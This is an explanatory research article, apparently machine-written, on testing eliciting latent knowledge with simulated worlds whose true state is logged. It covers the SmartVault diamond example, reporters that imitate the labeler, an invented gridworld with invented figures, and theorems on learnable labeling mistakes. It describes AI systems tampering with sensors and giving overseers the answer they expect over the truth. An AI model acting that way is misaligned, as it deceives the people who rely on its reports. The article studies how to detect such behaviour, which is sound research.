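# Simulated worlds with a fully known state as tests for eliciting latent knowledge

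## What problem are simulated worlds meant to help with?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows in plain words, when the people who train it can check only what they can see. The knowledge is "latent" from their point of view because the system may receive information they lack, or draw better conclusions from the same information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) on behalf of the Alignment Research Center, an organization that works on the theory of aligning powerful AI systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stricter oversight than they had in training, still describes the problem in the same terms.

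A simulated world is an artificial environment such as a gridworld (a board of cells on which an agent moves one step at a time), a physics engine or a video game. Because a program computes everything that happens there, an experimenter can log the world's complete true state at each step. The experimenter can also restrict the labeler, meaning whoever answers the questions used as training data, to a rendered observation, which is a picture or a set of readings that the program derives from the true state. The motivation for this setup comes from a thought experiment about a vault.

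### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner watches the room through a camera but does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a sophisticated robber, so an AI system runs them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the developers train another model to imitate those judgments. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well.

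A person can follow some action sequences from beginning to end, but many are far too complicated, and for those the owner has only the footage. But footage of a diamond on its pedestal fits more than one state of the room. The actions may have replaced the diamond with a fake, or left the camera no longer showing the room. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the 2022 write-up of a contest for solutions, describes a simple version in which a robber puts a screen in front of the lens, plays a movie of the room with the diamond in it, and takes the diamond. If the screen goes up between two camera frames, the footage shows no sign of the switch.

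This is tampering, which means acting to make the observations look good without making the state good. It can happen without anything in the vault intending to deceive, because the search procedure ranks action sequences by how their footage looks. A sequence that lets the screen go up can score as high as one that stops the robber.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to add more sensors, such as cameras that watch each other, but do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool all of the sensors, and an owner who keeps adding more to guard against the vault's own controller is in an arms race with it. They would rather ask the system whether the footage shows what is really going on.

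Christiano and colleagues argue from the predictor's accuracy that it contains information such a question could elicit. Suppose the screen later rips and the camera shows an empty pedestal. To forecast the rip correctly, a predictor must have computed that a screen stood there, or something equivalent. In this sense it "knows" about the theft. They give no formal definition of knowledge, only informal criteria. The most useful is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that this tracking helps the model predict well. They also consider only mundane questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room, which don't require a theory of lying.

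### The reporter and the obvious way to train it

The developers attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

To train the reporter, most people would first try the baseline strategy, in which developers let a weak AI run the vault so that humans can work out everything that happens from the footage and the actions. The weak AI may attempt tampering, but only so clumsily that everyone sees it. Humans answer questions about these episodes only when they are very confident, and the reporter learns from their answers. The developers hope it will keep answering correctly when a stronger system runs the vault and humans can no longer follow what happens. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has to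 work out what is going on and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

They then look for a coherent case in which the hope fails. In the case they describe, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables (nodes) in which arrows mark what depends on what, and each node has a probability distribution over its values given the values of the nodes it depends on. The predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the actions, works out the probabilities of everything else, and outputs the later footage. The humans who supply the answers have a different Bayes net. They see all the footage and the actions, infer the rest, and answer from the nodes in their net that bear on the question.

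Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than this. But they argue that a training method that works on a messy predictor has no obvious reason to fail on a tidy one, so failing on a tidy one counts against the method.

The two nets can represent the world with different concepts, which is called an ontology mismatch. The human's might contain a node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have no node for the diamond, only a node for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. This mismatch is easy to bridge by searching the positions for the diamond and looking up which of the human's categories its coordinates belong to.

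A direct translator is a reporter that maps what the predictor has worked out into the human's concepts and answers from the result. A reporter could instead take only the footage and the actions from the predictor, run the human's own inference on them, and give the answer a human would reach, even if it differs from what the human should believe. Christiano and colleagues call this second kind of reporter the human simulator.

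An appendix to their report illustrates the difference with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step by three fixed rules. The imagined humans see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. They explain changes in these counts with a short list of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. The predictor has a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator converts each history into cell counts, computes what a human would infer from them, and averages the results, weighting each history by its probability. Both procedures are well defined and start from the same internal state.

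### One easy episode and one misleading one

Suppose that in one training episode, a robber takes the diamond in full view of the camera and leaves. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the direct translator answers no because the predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in the robber's pack. The human simulator also answers no because any human would conclude from the footage of the bare pedestal that the diamond is gone. The human label is also no.

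In the screen example, the predictor's nodes again represent the diamond as being in the robber's pack, so the direct translator again answers no. The footage shows a diamond on a pedestal, so a human would say the diamond is safe, and the human simulator answers yes. This is a disagreement case, an episode in which the labeler's answer differs from the true state. The two reporters give different answers only in such cases.

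Let t be the true answer in an episode and a the labeler's answer. If the predictor has the facts right, the direct translator outputs t, while the human simulator outputs a. Training penalizes any difference between the reporter's output and a, and this penalty is called the loss. The human simulator therefore has zero loss on every possible dataset. The direct translator has zero loss wherever t = a, and the baseline strategy tries to keep only those episodes. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, so it favors neither reporter when both have zero loss. If the data included a confident mistake by the labeler, it would favor the human simulator. Without such mistakes, something else must determine which reporter training produces, such as a tendency to find the simpler of two solutions. Which reporter is simpler depends on the case.

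If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing, because the search procedure can still pick the screen, and the reporter's answers will now support that choice.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They draw the training setup as a causal diagram in which the feedback on an answer cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe. Their "evaluation simulator" generalizes the human simulator: it gives the answer that the evaluator, human or otherwise, believes to be true. They prove that a training method may produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, and if the method does not distinguish among agents that perform optimally in training. In one of their examples, a model learns to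 classify code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's flawless verdicts. The model may have learned to judge correctness or to predict the engineer's verdicts, and these would give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it does not apply to methods that distinguish between equally successful agents, for example by looking at their internal computation. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers share the same variables, so the ambiguity arises even without an ontology mismatch, a point the vault story obscures.

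### Why nobody can simply label the misleading episodes

The analysis suggests adding some disagreement cases with true labels to the training data, so that the human simulator is penalized for getting them wrong. Christiano and colleagues agree that with ground truth in place of human judgment, "we'd be in better shape." But someone has to supply those labels, and a person who can label the screen episode correctly has some evidence of the screen and so is no longer misled. Better instruments help labelers see more, but there is still a limit to what they can see.

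Having different people write the labels and watch the footage partly solves this. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool a second human who sees only the footage and the actions, and then writes the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and wrongly concludes that the camera is sound. The operator still labels the episode correctly, and a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

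So the real world does supply some misleading episodes with true labels. Christiano and colleagues object that people can correctly label only the episodes they are ingenious enough to figure out. A reporter could imitate a more diligent human, one who checks all hundred vulnerabilities, and match every label the operator writes. It would still miss an attack that exploits, for example, a fact about transistors that no human knows.

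Hindsight has a similar limit, because it corrects labels only for tampering that eventually fails. When the screen rips, the owner learns the truth and can correct the label. But Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists as one difficulty of ELK that after tampering there may be no further action that would ever reveal anything wrong. The owner records such episodes as safe diamonds, so a collection of known real-world deceptions will lean toward the clumsy ones.

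### What a log changes

In a simulated world, the experimenter can know the true state without relying on the camera. The program that moves the diamond into the robber's pack also writes the new position to a log, whatever the rendered picture shows. The experimenter can therefore show the labeler only the picture, train a reporter on the labeler's answers to easy episodes, and check the reporter's answers against the log in episodes where the picture is misleading. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) took this approach in settings including a vault written as a short computer program. It withheld the true labels of the hard examples from the methods under test and used them to score the results. The labels had to be withheld because a reporter trained on the log would have help that isn't available in the real world.

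Christiano had proposed experiments on this pattern some months before the vault report, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). His main example was translation. Developers would train a language model to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of French words, then ask it about tone, which its training answers had not covered. Nobody will be able to check answers in this last category "when it really counts," he wrote, but in the experiment bilingual speakers can. He worried that honest answers to questions about French are close to something already in the text language models learn from, while plausible nonsense about French is not, so a model might answer honestly because such answers resemble its training text. To avoid this, he suggested using games, such as having a model that plays StarCraft explain the state of play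 without ever having read anything about StarCraft.

Simulated worlds may be too simple to test the hard cases. The Alignment Research Center's list of hard features includes a predictor whose Bayes net is vastly larger than the human's, with single human concepts that depend on a sizable fraction of its nodes. In a gridworld of a few dozen cells, the diamond's location may be a single variable that any reporter can look up. Honest answers there would be weak evidence about a predictor for which honest translation is long and takes a lot of computation. Christiano did not expect models of the time, such as OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, to learn to tell people what they want to hear, though he thought the problem would eventually be severe. Even with a stronger model, there would still be very little to translate in the same small gridworld.

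Simulated worlds may also be too regular. A programmer writes the rules and often the list of ways to tamper, so crude and hidden tampering come from the same few lines of code and may share a recognizable pattern. A reporter that learned the pattern from the crude cases would flag the hidden ones too. The Alignment Research Center's list, by contrast, allows for undetectable tampering that resembles detectable tampering in no way a human could understand. Regularity could also distort results in the opposite direction. If the labeler is a short program, its mistakes follow a fixed rule, which a reporter may find much easier to imitate than a person's judgment.

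## How is a simulated world turned into a test of honest reporting?

To turn the vault story into an experiment, a researcher has to write the world as a program and decide which parts each participant may see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of the notation while studying a related problem, in which people reward an AI system for behavior they only partly observe. The paper's world has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. An observation function takes the state and returns what the human sees.

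A log can only count as the truth if the state it records is complete. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual requirement that a state retain everything from the past that helps predict what happens next. A single picture often fails this requirement because it can show where a robber stands but not which way he is walking.

A test of honest reporting adds two functions to the simulated world. Let s be the full sequence of states in an episode and R(s) the sequence of pictures that the renderer computes from it. The truth function takes the states and returns truth(s), the correct answer to a fixed question. The labeler function takes only the pictures and returns label(R(s)), the labeler's answer. The labeler may be a person, a rule or another model, as long as it has no access to s, but the choice affects the results.

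### An invented vault

The following gridworld is invented, and so are all the results given for it.

The board is an 11-by-11 grid with a diamond on a pedestal in the center, and each episode lasts 20 steps. A robber enters at the middle of one edge at step 2, moves one cell per step, reaches the pedestal at step 7, takes the diamond if he can, and leaves. At each step, the vault's controller can wait, lower a cage over the pedestal, or raise a screen in front of the camera. Lowering the cage at step 4 protects the diamond, but step 9 is too late because the robber has already taken it. Once the screen is up, it has a small chance of falling at each later step.

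The state consists of the step number, the positions of the diamond and the robber, and whether the cage and the screen are in place. The renderer draws the board as it is unless the screen is up, in which case it draws the opening picture, which has a diamond on the pedestal and no robber. The true answer is "safe" if the diamond is on the pedestal at step 20 and "gone" otherwise. The labeler is a rule that answers "safe" if the last picture shows a diamond on the pedestal and "gone" otherwise.

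In the original story by Christiano and colleagues, the owner also sees the controller's actions but cannot follow them. Anyone could follow the actions in this small world, so the test withholds them from the labeler to simulate the owner's lack of understanding.

### Disagreement cases

An episode is a disagreement case if label(R(s)) ≠ truth(s). In the invented vault, this happens when the controller raises the screen, the robber gets the diamond, and the screen is still up at step 20.

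Disagreement cases must exist whenever two episodes have the same pictures but different true answers. The labeler function gives the same answer for both episodes, so it is wrong about at least one. If the pictures always determine the answer, a careful labeler never errs, and the test cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A researcher should therefore check early on that the renderer hides information that affects the answer.

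Labelers are often unsure, and Lang and colleagues' definitions of error allow for this. Suppose a safe diamond is worth 1 and a missing one 0, and the labeler, having seen the pictures, thinks the diamond is safe with probability p. The overestimation error is the value the labeler expects minus the true value, or zero if that difference is negative, so it equals p when the diamond is gone and 0 when it is safe. The underestimation error reverses the subtraction, so it equals 1 − p when the diamond is safe and 0 when it is gone. The disagreement cases closest to the feared situation are those with a missing diamond and p near 1. If p were near one half, the developers of a real vault would realize that they did not know the answer.

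### Training the models and scoring the answers

The researcher first trains the predictor on pictures and actions from every kind of episode, including those with the screen up. This takes no labels, because the next picture shows whether a prediction was right. The screens sometimes fall, so the predictor has to keep track of the diamond behind them, as with the ripped screen in the original story.

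The reporter trains on the labeler's answers in episodes where label and truth agree. The more realistic way to get such episodes is to restrict how they arise, here by using only those in which the controller never raises the screen. Using the log to delete every disagreement would keep episodes in which the screen is up and the diamond happens to be safe, and no developer of a real vault could have vetted those. Roger and colleagues likewise restricted their data, building their "trusted set" from an easy part where the measurements always match the truth.

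The researcher then tests the reporter on new episodes and counts the disagreement cases separately. Suppose there are 10,000 test episodes, and in 1,000 of them the last picture shows the diamond even though it is gone. Reporters A and B both answer correctly in 99% of the other 9,000. In the 1,000 disagreement cases, A says "gone" 950 times and B says it 20 times.

Overall, A is right in 9,860 of the 10,000 episodes (98.6%) and B in 8,930 (89.3%). B gives the labeler's wrong answer in 98% of the disagreement cases, but someone who saw only the overall figures might take it for a slightly less accurate version of A. The overall gap also depends on how many disagreement cases the researcher included. With 100 of them among the 10,000 episodes and the same error rates, A would score 99.0% and B 98.0%.

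A high score on disagreement cases is not enough either. A reporter that always said "gone" would get all 1,000 right. So would one that said "gone" whenever the screen was up, even though it had only learned to detect screens. The other 9,000 episodes should therefore include many with the screen up and the diamond safe. If there are 1,000 of these, the screen detector gets them all wrong and scores at most 8,000 out of 9,000, or 88.9%. A scored 99%, so it is not just detecting screens.

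Roger and colleagues build the comparison into their main score. They take only the examples in which every measurement looks good and divide them into "real positives", where the outcome is also good, and "fake positives", where it is not. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a reporter that only outputs "safe" or "gone", with ties counted as half, the score equals the average of its accuracy on the two groups. If the 1% error rate also holds for the real positives, A scores 0.97 and B scores 0.505, barely better than guessing.

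If a question has only two possible answers, every wrong answer in a disagreement case is also the labeler's answer, so a confused reporter can look like an imitator. Asking which cell the diamond is in would help distinguish the two, because an imitator would name the pedestal every time, while a confused reporter would also name other cells.

### The ceiling reporter

B may have scored low without being dishonest, because the predictor may have lost track of the diamond behind the screen and left B with nothing better to report. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the answer the agent itself considers most probable. Comparing an answer with the log alone only tests whether it is truthful.

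To measure how often the true answer can be recovered from the predictor's internal computation, the researcher trains a ceiling reporter. It has the same design as A and B and reads the same computation, but it is trained on the logged true answers, including those for disagreement cases. The training episodes must be separate from the test episodes. In the invented test, the ceiling reporter gets 960 of the 1,000 disagreement cases right, so a reporter of this design could have recovered the answer nearly every time. A did almost as well without training on any disagreement cases, while B recovered almost none of the answers.

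If the ceiling reporter had only been guessing whether a diamond behind the screen was still there, B's score would be little evidence of dishonesty. Even a high score for the ceiling reporter doesn't show that the predictor "knew" the answer, because the reporter may have worked it out from other things the predictor represents.

### What editing the state adds

A researcher can also stop a simulated world, change one thing, and run it again. This produces pairs of episodes that differ in a known way.

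Suppose in two episodes the controller raises the screen at step 1 and it stays up to the end. The cage comes down at step 4 in the first episode and at step 9 in the second. Both episodes produce the same 20 pictures, but the diamond is safe in the first and gone in the second. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both episodes, while the direct translator gives different answers. The Alignment Research Center used a pair of this kind in its contest write-up.

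The write-up considers rewarding reporters for answers that vary in such cases, then gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities that a human would consider consistent with the pictures. Its answers would vary without tracking the diamond. In a simulated world, the researcher can detect this by checking the answers against the log and giving credit only when both answers in a pair are right. If the random reporter says "safe" with probability p, independently each time, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. A human simulator never gets both right, and a direct translator with an accurate predictor always does.

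In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used joint scoring to test models that generate video. They wrote 50 pairs of cases with the same first frame and action but a different hidden value, which calls for a different ending. They give the example of a locked chest that should open only if the player holds a key, which is not visible in the frame. A model that draws the same ending every time would get half the clips right but would fail every pair. The best of eleven models, when given the rule but not the required ending, got both endings right in 32% of the pairs.

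Such a pair can test a reporter's honesty only if the predictor's inputs differ between the two episodes. In the cage example the predictor receives the actions, so it has evidence about which episode it is in. Suppose the researcher instead edits the simulation directly, moving the diamond from the pedestal to the robber's pack while the screen is up and changing nothing else. The pictures and actions stay the same, so the predictor's computation does too, and even a perfect direct translator has to give the same answer for both episodes. This kind of edit is still a useful check. If a reporter tells the two episodes apart more often than chance, information about the true state is reaching it by a route the researcher has overlooked.

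The researcher can also keep the state and change the picture. For example, the researcher can render the episode in which the cage came down too late once through the usual camera and once through a second camera that the screen does not block. The direct translator outputs "gone" for both pictures, while the human simulator outputs "safe" for the first and "gone" for the second.

Other changes to the picture, such as a different floor color, should not affect the reporter's answer. If they do, that is a sign that the reporter depends on surface appearance. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, randomized textures, lighting and camera position while training a robot arm in simulation, so that the arm would learn to ignore these features.

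The table gives the answers for each pair, assuming that the predictor is accurate wherever its inputs allow.

| Pair | True answers | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, cage lowered at step 4 or step 9 | safe, gone | safe, gone | safe, safe |
| Same pictures and actions, diamond moved by hand | safe, gone | same answer twice | safe, safe |
| Same state, blocked camera or clear camera | gone, gone | gone, gone | safe, gone |
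| Same state, bare pedestal in view, different lighting | gone, gone | gone, gone | gone, gone |

Chance events can spoil any of these comparisons. In the invented vault, the screen falls at random, so it might fall in one episode of a pair and not the other. The researcher has to save the state of the random number generator along with the rest of the world's state, and start both episodes from that saved state.

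### Gridworlds, physics engines and game engines

The complete state of a gridworld is small, and restarting from any point takes almost no computation. *Twin* (2026) studies an agent that builds its own model of an unknown game while playing. In the small games of a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, the researchers returned to states the agent had visited and used the game engine to compute the true outcomes of actions it had never tried there. This gave them 20,790 combinations of state and action that the agent had not seen. The agent's models predicted the next frame correctly in 70.1% of these, compared with 98.9% of the combinations it had seen. A researcher could build disagreement cases in the same way, by returning to a harmless moment and trying every action.

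Even in a simple world such as the game of Othello, a hand edit can produce a board that no sequence of legal moves could reach, which makes a model's response to it hard to interpret. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) avoids this problem with Rayworld, a flat world containing two moving discs. Eight numbers give the discs' positions and velocities, and the renderer casts 128 rays to turn these into a one-dimensional picture. The researchers make only edits that keep both discs inside the field of view and apart, so every edited state is valid. In one version, a disc disappears for 1 to 12 frames, and a predictor can forecast its return only by keeping track of its position while it is gone.

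A physics engine computes how bodies move and collide, and it can log continuous quantities such as velocity, contact force, mass and friction. A picture of the simulated scene takes many more numbers to describe than the scene's state. In the simplest task Pinto and colleagues used, the state is described by four numbers and the picture by 30,000.

Physics engines are particularly good for hiding facts because a change in mass or friction need not alter how a scene looks. In *OneWorld*, He, Ding and Yang (2026) made some groups of episodes with the same visible opening scene but different hidden physical properties, and other groups with the same complete starting state but different actions. They note that when an object barely moves after a push, many physical configurations may fit the result, while a strong push narrows them down. A question about friction is therefore a fair test of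 a reporter only after the predictor has seen something that depends on friction.

Edits take more care here than on a board. The robotics textbook shows that a constraint on a part's position also restricts its velocity. If a drawer slides on a rail, for instance, an edit has to leave the drawer on the rail, with any velocity pointing along the rail.

Game engines offer the richest scenes and a different kind of state. *From Pixels to States* (2026), which compares game engines with learned models of game worlds, lists variables such as health, stamina and equipment, which an engine updates by explicit rules. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) combines a game engine with a video model, and its engine keeps updating an object after it leaves the field of view. Ordinary play therefore produces hidden facts, and no one has to program a screen to hide an object.

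The log may be incomplete, however. *Marionette* (2026) records gameplay both as video and as 276 numbers per frame describing the state, and it allows researchers to change the state that drives the picture without changing the renderer. Such a recording contains only the variables its makers chose, so a truth function can use only those. Edits can also contradict the rest of the game. For example, removing a key from a player's inventory after the player has used it to open a door may create a state that ordinary play would never reach.

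### Privileged state, and keeping it from the reporter

Robot learning researchers have long divided information in a similar way, and they call some of it "privileged" knowledge. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as hidden state that is available in simulation but not in the real environment, such as terrain type, friction and damping.

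Pinto and colleagues trained two networks together. The actor chose the robot's movements from rendered images, while the critic, which estimates how well the actor is doing and helps train it, received the full state. After training, the actor needed only images, and it worked on a real robot without any training on real-world data. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent that was given the true layout of the streets and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. They then used it to train a second agent that had only camera images, which completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark for simulated driving. The practice is now common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that 23 of 113 methods train a teacher on privileged state and then a student on what a robot can observe.

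This work shows that the technical arrangement is practical, but not that the images mislead anyone. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each image in Pinto and colleagues' experiments gave a virtually complete, unobstructed view of the workspace. A labeler looking at those images would have had few chances to be wrong about where a block was.

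A roboticist wants the privileged state to help the student as much as possible, but in a reporting test it may help only the ceiling reporter and the person who scores the answers. If it reaches A or B in training, their scores are no evidence of how well they would report on a real vault.

Information about the hidden state can reach the reporter in unexpected ways. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), an AI model with access to the simulation's state coached another model that had only a robot's observations. With only spoken-style hints, the coached model earned full reward on every attempt at a football task and a welding task. A written comment or an error message in a reporter's input could likewise reveal where the diamond is. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that filters privileged values out of observations, error messages and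 tool outputs, and runs automated tests to check that only one module can read the privileged state.

Timing can also give away the answer. All episodes in the invented vault last 20 steps, because if they ended when the robber left with the diamond, a reporter could detect theft by counting frames. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), a study of what video models retain about hidden objects, reports a related mistake in the first version of one test, which included moments after the object had come back into view. The researchers caught the mistake before publication.

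A researcher can also search for leaks directly with a probe, a small network trained to predict one fact from another network's internal activity. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on teachers that students can imitate, describes an experiment in which only the teacher had access to the target's location, one of four corners. The aim was to keep this information out of the teacher's internal representation. A probe identified the corner with 25.4% accuracy, against 25% for chance, while a similar probe identified the agent's position with 100% accuracy. The researchers tested for the corner only at the start of each episode, because the agent's later position could itself have revealed it.

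The invented vault could use the same method. In each episode, the program would draw a random number, write it to the log, and let it affect nothing else. The predictor would have no legitimate way to learn that number, so a probe that could read it from the reporter's inputs would reveal a leak.

Information from the log can leak into the test even if no reporter ever sees the log. If the researcher trains fifty reporters and keeps the one that does best on the disagreement cases, they have used the log to choose it. The researcher has to choose the reporter using the labeler's answers in easy episodes, and look at the disagreement scores only afterwards.

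## Who labels the episodes, and what do labeling errors teach?

The labeler in the invented vault is a rule that checks whether the last picture shows a diamond. A researcher could replace it with a program that reasons about probabilities, a small neural network, or a person who watches the pictures. A dishonest reporter imitates the labeler, and some labelers are much easier to imitate than others. The choice of labeler also determines which mistakes get into the training data and whether a reporter can learn to predict them.

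### Four labelers for the same vault

A hand-written rule makes perfectly predictable errors. The vault's rule is wrong in exactly the episodes where the last picture shows the diamond although it is gone. A reporter can copy the rule by using one cell of one picture, which is probably easier than finding where the predictor tracks a diamond behind a screen. If the reporter imitates the rule, the reason may simply be that the researcher made imitation too easy. The researcher would learn more from an honest reporter, because training would have produced it even though imitation was easy.

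An ideal Bayesian observer is a program that starts with a probability for every possible history of the world, discards the histories that don't fit the pictures, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It makes no inference errors, so its mistakes come only from missing evidence or a wrong model of the world. The imagined humans in the Game of Life example by Christiano and colleagues work this way. They put whatever their short list of objects can't explain into catch-all types called "active" and "stable".

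Suppose such an observer watches the vault and believes that one episode in ten has no robber, and that the controller raises the screen at step 1 in one episode in a thousand. It sees 20 pictures of a diamond in an empty room. By its estimates, an episode with no robber is about 100 times as likely as one with a screen, so it is about 99% sure that the diamond is safe. But in this vault a robber comes every time, and an observer with the right model would know at once that it was looking at a screen.

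These errors are as predictable as the rule's errors, but to copy them a reporter needs the observer's starting probabilities and its method of inference. That takes only a few numbers in a vault this small, but it could take a lot of computation in a larger world. The researcher can also change one of the starting probabilities to get a labeler that makes different errors.

When a reporter imitates a human's wrong model of the world, its answers can show signs of the error. Christiano and colleagues imagine a harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions that leads to tampering 49% of the time, although a human would say 1%. The vault really protects the diamond in 1% of cases with this feature, so the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe in about half of them. The human considers tampering and real protection equally likely, so a human simulator assigns about 25% to each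 and almost never reports both together. A direct translator assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to real protection, and treats the two events as independent. A researcher could look for the human simulator's pattern across many episodes, although Christiano and colleagues add that a bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide it.

When a small neural network labels the episodes, its errors are a fixed function of the pictures, but usually nobody can describe that function briefly, and copying it exactly might take a network of similar size. The reporter may not copy all of the errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023) in which strong language models trained on weaker models' answers copied only some of the weaker models' errors.

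Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a student will learn from such a labeler. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the value of a weak supervisor depends on how its errors relate to the way the student learns, and that this relation cannot be determined from unlabeled data. The theory covers only linear learners with squared loss, and all the experiments are synthetic. Still, it suggests that using two equally accurate small networks as labelers could produce very different tests of a reporter. In a simulated world, the researcher can use the log to see where each network errs and whether the reporter errs there too.

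ELK is about real human labelers, who are also the hardest to study. Their lapses of attention are unpredictable, but they also misread some situations in the same way. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré recount how a robot hand on video fooled its human evaluators, who thought it had grasped an object when it had only moved between the object and the camera. Imitating everything about a person would be very difficult, but imitating this mistake takes only the rule that a hand in front of an object is holding it.

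Imitating people may also be easy because the predictor has already learned to predict them. Christiano and colleagues think that if developers train the predictor and reporter together, the reporter will almost inevitably reuse what the predictor has learned about people. In a gridworld without people, the predictor can't learn about them, so in this respect imitation is harder there than in reality.

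### Mistakes a reporter can learn

Suppose a labeler gets 100 of 10,000 training episodes wrong. If the errors are random, the label is right about 99% of the time in any kind of episode the reporter can recognize. The truth is then the best guess at the label, so no reporter can reliably predict the labels better than the direct translator. Now suppose the labeler errs only when the screen is up and the diamond is gone, and labels all 100 of those episodes "safe". The direct translator matches 99% of the labels, while the human simulator matches all of them. The labeler is equally accurate in both cases, but its feedback rewards dishonesty only in the second.

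Friedl and colleagues say, roughly, that an evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given everything the agent sees, the answer the evaluator will most probably endorse differs from the answer that is most probably true. Whether a mistake is learnable therefore depends on the error rate within a kind of situation the agent can recognize. If the labeler said "safe" in 40% of the episodes with a screen and a missing diamond, the answer most likely to be endorsed in those episodes would still be "gone". At 60%, it would be "safe".

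They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluation. By "robustly capable" they mean that the agent does as well as possible by the training objective, even when conditions change. The proof goes as follows:

1. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise.
2. An optimal agent therefore gives the answer that the evaluator will most probably endorse.
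3. To be optimal under changing conditions, an agent needs an accurate model of its environment, by an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt. The agent can therefore tell the probable verdict from the probable truth.
4. Where these differ, it gives the verdict, which it does not believe.

If training reaches the optimum, a learner's bias toward honest solutions cannot help here, because an honest agent is no longer optimal. A real training run may stop short of the optimum, and then the bias could still matter.

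The detailed version of the proof requires only that the agent be optimal under training conditions, so it doesn't settle how an agent that has copied one kind of mistake will handle another. A reporter might say "safe" whenever the screen is up, as it learned to do from its labels, and still report honestly that a robber has swapped the diamond for glass. This would be easy to test in a simulated world by including screens in the training data and fakes only in the test data.

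The example also depends on how the researcher scores answers. A reporter that outputs probabilities can score slightly better by learning any difference in error rates, even one far below one half. If the labeler wrongly says "safe" in 5% of screen episodes and 0.1% of others, the best-scoring reporter will learn both rates. It may still give "gone" the higher probability in screen episodes, but that probability will partly reflect the labeler's errors.

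### What flawless labels leave undecided

Friedl and colleagues' other theorem concerns an evaluator that errs only outside training. To prove it, they compare two goals an agent could have, giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no errors in training, the same behavior is optimal for both goals there, but the goals diverge outside training. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore among the best possible agents in training, and a method that does not favor any of these agents over the others may produce it or an honest one.

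Besides shared variables, both theorems assume that every question asks for the value of a single variable and that the agent sees its own inputs correctly. The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. A real SmartVault would violate this condition, because the owner uses the answers to choose among plans. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. The Bayesian observer that believes in quiet nights has a wrong model, so it is a harder case than the one they formalize.

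The feedback in both theorems depends only on behavior, so inspecting the agent's computation could help. If the labels are flawless, developers would also have some reason to trust the agent if they knew that their training method tends to find honest solutions first. Experiments can measure how often it does.

### How many errors are too many?

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling errors aside, because training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data. They acknowledge other views, including the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, that the best possible predictor of the labels would always have to take account of the person giving them. They reply that many ways to remove or tolerate errors are promising, while a learner that prefers the human simulator looks like a more fundamental obstacle. A method that favored honest reporters when trained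 on perfect data would still do so with some small number of errors.

This margin can be written as a simple inequality. Let N be the number of training examples, e the share of them with learnable errors, and c the extra loss that the direct translator incurs on each. Let b be the strength of the learner's preference for the direct translator, measured in the same units as the total loss. Roughly, training favors the direct translator as long as

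N × e × c < b.

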